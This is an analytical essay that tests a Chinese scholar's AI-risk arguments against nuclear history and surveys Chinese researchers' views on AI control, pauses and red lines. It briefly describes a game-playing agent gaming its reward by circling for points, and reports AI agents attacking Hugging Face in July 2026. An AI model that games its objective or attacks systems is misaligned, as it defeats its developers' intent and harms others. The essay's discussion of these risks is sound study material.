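Jiang supported his concession with the example of Einstein, whom he called a promoter of the Manhattan Project. But Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt was more cautious than Jiang made it sound. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939), Einstein called a powerful uranium bomb conceivable but far from certain, and thought it might be too heavy for an aircraft. He recommended contact with the physicists, a supply of uranium ore and money to speed up experiments. About Germany, he reported only that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines, and that the son of a senior German official was attached to a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American work. Jiang said Einstein reported German work on a bomb, which better fits a letter of March 1940, reprinted in *Albert Einstein's letters to President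 Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997). Einstein wrote there that German uranium research was going on in great secrecy and had spread to a second institute.

Einstein's part in the project was also smaller than Jiang suggested. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014) that by early 1941 the committee Roosevelt set up after the letter had still not persuaded the scientists in charge that a bomb was worth trying to build. The decisive push came later that year from British scientists, who had concluded that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans thought. Einstein never worked on the bomb, and US Army intelligence refused him clearance in July 1940.

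Jiang says Einstein came to see the bomb itself as evil, but that doesn't quite match the regret Einstein expressed. According to the American Museum of Natural History's *The Manhattan Project*, he told *Newsweek* that he would have done nothing had he known Germany would fail to develop a bomb, so his regret was about misjudging a rival. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942, while his armaments chief and physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years. The magazine still considers the American scientists right to have pressed ahead in 1942, given how little they knew. Einstein's case shows that the race argument can be reasonable and still rest on a false belief, which is a stronger reason for good intelligence about rivals than for stopping at the source.

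Joseph Rotblat, another physicist who signed the 1955 manifesto, is a better example of what Jiang meant by "for now", because he saw work that began as a necessity continue after the need had passed. In *Rotblat Account*, he explains that he joined the bomb project for fear of a German bomb and asked to leave in late 1944, when it became clear that Germany had given up on building one. Many colleagues who had shared his motive stayed, most often citing "pure and simple scientific curiosity" about whether their calculations would prove correct. Wei gives a very similar explanation of why a designer would try the traffic-light system. The project's purpose had also shifted. Its director, General Leslie Groves, had remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the real aim was to subdue the Soviets.

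Jiang also told the audience that the manifesto demanded a ban on using nuclear weapons. In *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, Russell and Einstein (1955) in fact urged governments to give up war itself, and called the hope of making war tolerable by banning modern weapons "illusory". They argued that both sides would start making hydrogen bombs once fighting began, because a side that had them would defeat a side that did not. This is also Lin's argument, and it appears in the document that Jiang used against the bomb. Russell and Einstein still welcomed an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons as a first step, because it would ease tension and, if each side believed that the other had kept its word, reduce the fear of a surprise attack.

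### Building reluctantly

Jiang proposed no treaty in the debate, but his example of "Two Bombs, One Satellite" points towards one. The phrase usually stands for patriotism and self-reliance, but he used it straight after his remarks on Einstein, so it more likely meant building a weapon without approving of it than merely working hard on military AI. *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), which announced the country's first nuclear test, explained the bomb in those terms, saying that China was developing nuclear weapons "under compulsion" and would not have needed them if other countries had accepted a complete ban. On the same day the government promised never to use them first and again proposed that all countries prohibit and destroy them, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

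If Jiang meant his concession in this spirit, it turns his call to stop into a policy of reluctant development, with limits on use from the first day and a standing offer to disarm. This position is coherent, and Lin's argument does not address it. But its record is discouraging. Countries with nuclear weapons did not accept the ban, and China still has its own weapons more than sixty years later.

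An agreement on AI would also be harder to verify than one on missiles, which inspectors can count. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warns that a country can fake progress in AI and so provoke its rivals into a race. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), of Jiang's own university, argue in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy") that comparing AI to nuclear technology hides real differences in how the two work and cause harm. They add that a Cold War picture of China and the United States may leave out everyone else. If so, an agreement between those two governments would not be enough.

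According to Geopolitechs, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. He wanted countries to govern AI jointly, but also to spread its benefits and work together on new breakthroughs, whereas China's 1964 proposal had asked them to give up a weapon.

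## How widely are his warnings shared in China?

Jiang's fullest statements on AI date from April 2015 and July 2017, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so they don't show whether later systems have changed his mind. Wei's and Lin's replies to him also date from 2017. Other Chinese scholars and engineers have written about the same dangers without addressing him. Their work can show who shares his concerns, but not what they think of his arguments.

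Public statements by Chinese experts need careful reading. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, which covers three leading researchers, notes that experts rarely contradict Communist Party guidelines but have a good deal of freedom where the leadership has not settled on a view. The three made most of their remarks in Chinese, many of them to purely Chinese audiences, so they were probably not saying things for the benefit of foreigners.

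### Is the fear a mistake?

Two months after Liu's article, William Wang (2015), then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, asked in *奇点理论* ("Singularity theory") whether predictions of superintelligence were science. He was responding to a blog post that had spread on WeChat in Chinese translation that February, and to Kurzweil, whose ideas the post drew on. Wang objected that Kurzweil's prediction for 2045 lacked a precise mathematical statement, a checkable measure and a repeatable experiment. He added that Kurzweil sold expensive longevity supplements to people who hoped to live that long.

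Jiang has examined *Nature* in a similar way, asking who profits from a scientific reputation. A commercial motive is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Wang's objection about evidence is stronger, and it also counts against the forecasts that Jiang passed on to Liu. It barely weakens Jiang's own view, which was only that nobody had shown machines could never surpass people.

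Wang thought there was no need to worry. Speech recognition still failed with children and strong accents, translation from Chinese was poor, and deep learning had made no breakthrough in reasoning or planning. He ended with a joke from Justine Cassell, a Carnegie Mellon professor, that people need only wait 20 minutes for the robots' batteries to run out. Jiang had already answered this when he told Liu that a machine spread across a network does not depend on one body. Wang's reassurance no longer holds because it depended on the machines' weaknesses, and most of those he listed have since gone.

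Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan, blames films for much of the public's fear of AI. In *阐释的偏差* ("Deviations of interpretation"), Xu (2022) explains that a film needs characters the audience can care about, and that algorithms make poor characters. Film-makers therefore give AI a face and a personality, and viewers readily assume that anything that looks human has a mind. Xu thinks films cause needless hope or panic by leading viewers to believe, falsely, that AI usually looks like a person, can know everything at once, and easily converses and sympathises with people.

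This is a fair criticism of some of what Jiang said. The machines he imagined agreeing to fail the Turing test have motives much like those of human rebels in a film. But the networked intelligence he feared has no face or body, and his argument about jobs doesn't draw on fiction.

Xu's case against the all-knowing machine is less successful. In *I, Robot*, a central computer decides to kill some people so that the rest can survive. Xu replies that fast calculation does not bring complete knowledge, and that the computer counts people only as consumers when they also produce things. He is right about the computer's mistake, but the mistake would not save its victims, and a machine that acts on a bad theory can be more dangerous than one that knows everything.

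Xu and Jiang also want different things from science fiction. Xu expects it to teach some science, and he recommends *Moneyball*, a film about a baseball team that chooses players by algorithm. Jiang values fiction that questions research, which a story can do even if it gets the technology of its day wrong. Xu gives good reasons not to rely on films to learn how AI works or how likely a disaster is, but these reasons don't undermine Jiang's use of fiction to raise questions. To show that the danger is imaginary, Xu would have to argue from the technology.

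In August 2022, Xu wrote that existing methods could hardly produce software that talked as freely as the operating system in the film *Her*. ChatGPT appeared three months later. In *“常人”“自欺”与聊天软件* ("'The they', 'bad faith' and chat software"), Xu (2023) called ChatGPT a combination of old chatbot methods and deep learning, with no real scientific innovation. Even if he is right, an old idea can still be dangerous on a much larger scale. In a second article that year, *缺乏知识图谱构建能力的ChatGPT* ("ChatGPT lacks the ability to build knowledge graphs"), Xu said that scholars who understood the program's errors could use it as a research adviser. He hoped it would spur Chinese developers to build a general AI without those defects, which is the stage at which Jiang expected people to start losing control.

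### Danger without a rebellion

Some historians of science hold views closer to Jiang's. Wang Yanyu (2020), of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, surveyed the field in *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI risk") and credited Liu Yidong with introducing the idea of "knowledge that can destroy" (致毁知识) in 1999. Liu has also argued that AI could threaten people before it surpasses them in general. Jiang was therefore not the first Chinese scholar to treat some knowledge as dangerous in itself.

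Wang Yanyu worries about AI that can change its goals or form new ones and then act on them. He thinks such a system will probably appear given enough time, because AI researchers keep trying to make their systems more autonomous and better at improving themselves. He does not expect machines to become conscious and take control. He considers that idea more philosophical than scientific, because neuroscientists cannot yet explain how the brain produces consciousness.

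Such a system could do harm without hating anyone, but some of Wang Yanyu's examples of lost control are poor. He counts the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019 as a case of AI out of control, but the aircraft's control system misread a sensor and formed no goal of its own. A boat-racing game that OpenAI used in its research is a better example. The program playing it learned to collect more points by circling than by racing, and kept circling while its boat caught fire and hit others. It was pursuing the score people had given it, not a goal it had invented, but in a way they had not intended. OpenAI's agents did the same on a far larger scale when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

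Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, believed by 2022 that researchers had already lost control of robots. In a speech quoted in Logogram, he said they had expected this to happen only when the machines approached human intelligence, but it had happened while that intelligence was still rudimentary. If Zhang is right, Jiang was too optimistic in expecting the loss of control to begin with strong AI.

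In the month after the July attack, Wang Qian and Zhang Wei, philosophers of technology at Dalian University of Technology, published an article dismissing the fear that AI might come to rule people. They had finished revising it in June. They think this fear comes from a misunderstanding of how AI works. In their view, AI imitates only some functions of the left half of the brain and can't replace human intuition and imagination. But the July attack didn't depend on AI having a complete human mind.

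Wang Qian and Zhang Wei are more persuasive about what people could lose to a machine that works perfectly. They take the example of Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Daoist book *Zhuangzi*, who cuts up oxen so skilfully that the work is good for his mind and body. If engineers built an intelligent knife that did the job better, it would be expensive to make and repair, a central plant would have to bring in cattle from far away, and the butcher would lose work that did him good. The first two objections disappear if the knife becomes cheap, but the butcher still loses that work.

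Jiang feared what unemployed people might do to society. Wang Qian and Zhang Wei are more worried about what people lose when they stop working, even if the state provides for them. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is more hopeful. He told Shen Qiusha (2023) in an interview for Wenhui Bao that people should return to creative work and to caring for children and the old, which would be the hardest work for AI to take over. This may answer Jiang's question about whether the new jobs are among the 90%, though care work would also have to pay enough to live on.

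### What would they stop?

Jiang wanted to stop some technologies at the source, which means acting before anyone has seen what they do. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University told Shen in May 2023 that regulators cannot predict a technology's effects before it exists, and that once it exists, they often find it too late or too expensive to act. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. Liang thought people had escaped it many times by adjusting as they went. For instance, car makers fitted brakes before cars went on general sale, and were still adding safety features such as airbags a century later.

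Engineers can learn from car crashes, but not from the kind of disaster Jiang feared most. Liang admitted that generative AI was advancing faster than earlier technologies.

Wang Yanyu comes closest to Jiang's remedy. He rejects the belief that science should have no forbidden zones, and he wants red lines around research that could cause serious social harm. The authorities would enforce them with fines, the withdrawal of funding and criminal prosecution. He does not want to end all AI research, and says he aims to keep its development healthy. Jiang also spoke in 2017 of stopping *some* technologies, so the main difference is that Wang Yanyu says more about who would stop them and how.

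Jiang's own evidence shows how hard it would be to agree on a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In July 2018, some 2,400 researchers from more than 90 countries signed a declaration against them. Two months later, at a United Nations meeting in Geneva, Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia all opposed formal negotiations on a ban. Companies were also divided. Google decided to leave an American military AI project after its employees protested, while Amazon and Microsoft continued to seek or do defence work. Lin's warning to Jiang that others would carry on therefore applies to red lines as well. Xu would not draw a red line against these weapons. He thinks that people will still choose where they fly and what they may attack, and that campaigners exaggerate the conflict between people and machines.

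In March 2023 Zeng was one of more than 1,000 people who signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, calling on laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He told Shen that large models could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks, and that companies were racing to build them while few said how they would prevent harm. He did not think six months was long enough to deal with the risks, but said it was much better than making no preparations.

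Zeng's reasoning is close to Jiang's advice to think before raising a tiger. But Zeng was not worried about a plot by machines, because he thought the AI of 2023 only looked intelligent and had no real understanding. He saw the pause as a time to prepare for further development, whereas Jiang wanted people to ask first whether to develop AI at all. Wang Qian and Zhang Wei leave Jiang's question open, since their advance assessment could lead to a halt in some lines of research. They want engineers and ethicists to judge together, because engineers and officials tend to give more weight to the benefits, while outsiders may miss the technology's main problem.

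Mei Hong, a computer scientist at Peking University, has called for a "cooling-off period", but this is much milder than it sounds. According to *我们不能主动让位* ("We must not volunteer to give way"), which a Peking University alumni association (2026) compiled largely from his speeches, he was complaining in November 2024 about hype and inflated expectations. The boundaries he proposes mostly concern how people use AI. He accepts machines that perceive better than people but urges great caution about machines that think. He also wants human experts to check what large models produce, and people to use simpler tools where they work better.

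Mei and Jiang both ask whether people should do something merely because they can. They disagree about where the technology is going, because Mei believes that today's large models cannot lead to general AI or go beyond what people expect of them. Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence told 智东西 in June 2026 that AI would increasingly solve problems that people had posed but could not solve. Huang's forecast has held up better so far. If large models keep advancing, Mei's caution about machines that think becomes more important, and he can no longer count on the technology to stop advancing by itself.

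Huang agrees with Jiang about the danger more than any of the others do, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In 2015, the year of Liu's article, he too wrote that nothing fundamental prevented machines from surpassing people. He hoped a "super brain" would be less narrow-minded than humanity, but admitted it might turn out to be a devil. He signed the pause letter in 2023, but Logogram reports that by mid-2025 he was saying people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp.

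By June 2026 Huang Tiejun considered self-improving AI "feasible but not controllable", according to 智东西's summary, though he did not want to overplay the danger. *智源黄铁军：人类与AI就是父母与孩子的关系* ("Huang Tiejun: humans and AI are parents and children"; Ren Xiaoning, 2026) reports that, at the same conference, he said people could not control AI or ensure it only did good. He still expected the two to find a way to live together. Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, did not fully accept the family comparison, saying that people fear every new technology at first and had once been afraid of fire.

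Jiang had used the example of children to show that a creation can surpass its maker, and Huang uses it to suggest that the maker can live with the result. But human children share their parents' needs and depend on them for years, and an AI might do neither. One of Huang's grounds for hope is that AI needs electricity while people need food, but this offers little reassurance because people need electricity too. Jiang asked Lin why anyone should build something that might wipe them out, and that question applies even more strongly to a scientist who says he cannot control it.

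Huang was more confident about robots. He told 智东西 that developers would never let them act freely, and that people could monitor everything a robot perceived and intended and correct it in time. This need not contradict his remarks about self-improving AI, but it makes the step from such robots to self-improving AI more important, and he did not say who should prevent that step.

Other scientists want safety research to catch up while development continues. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes that safety and capability advance at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. Developers who followed this rule strictly would have to slow down whenever safety fell behind. That would give Jiang part of what he wanted without a ban, but only if developers could measure safety well enough to tell when it had fallen behind.

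*What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong Ting, 2025) reports that scientists and officials from China, the United States and Europe nodded gravely when Hinton gave his warning in Shanghai in July 2025. Dong called this only an apparent consensus. Spending is a harder test of concern than public agreement. Huang has called for as much investment in dealing with risks as in development, while doubting that it would happen. Logogram found that Zhou's laboratory is among the best in China for both the amount and quality of its safety research, but that Huang's own academy has produced little.
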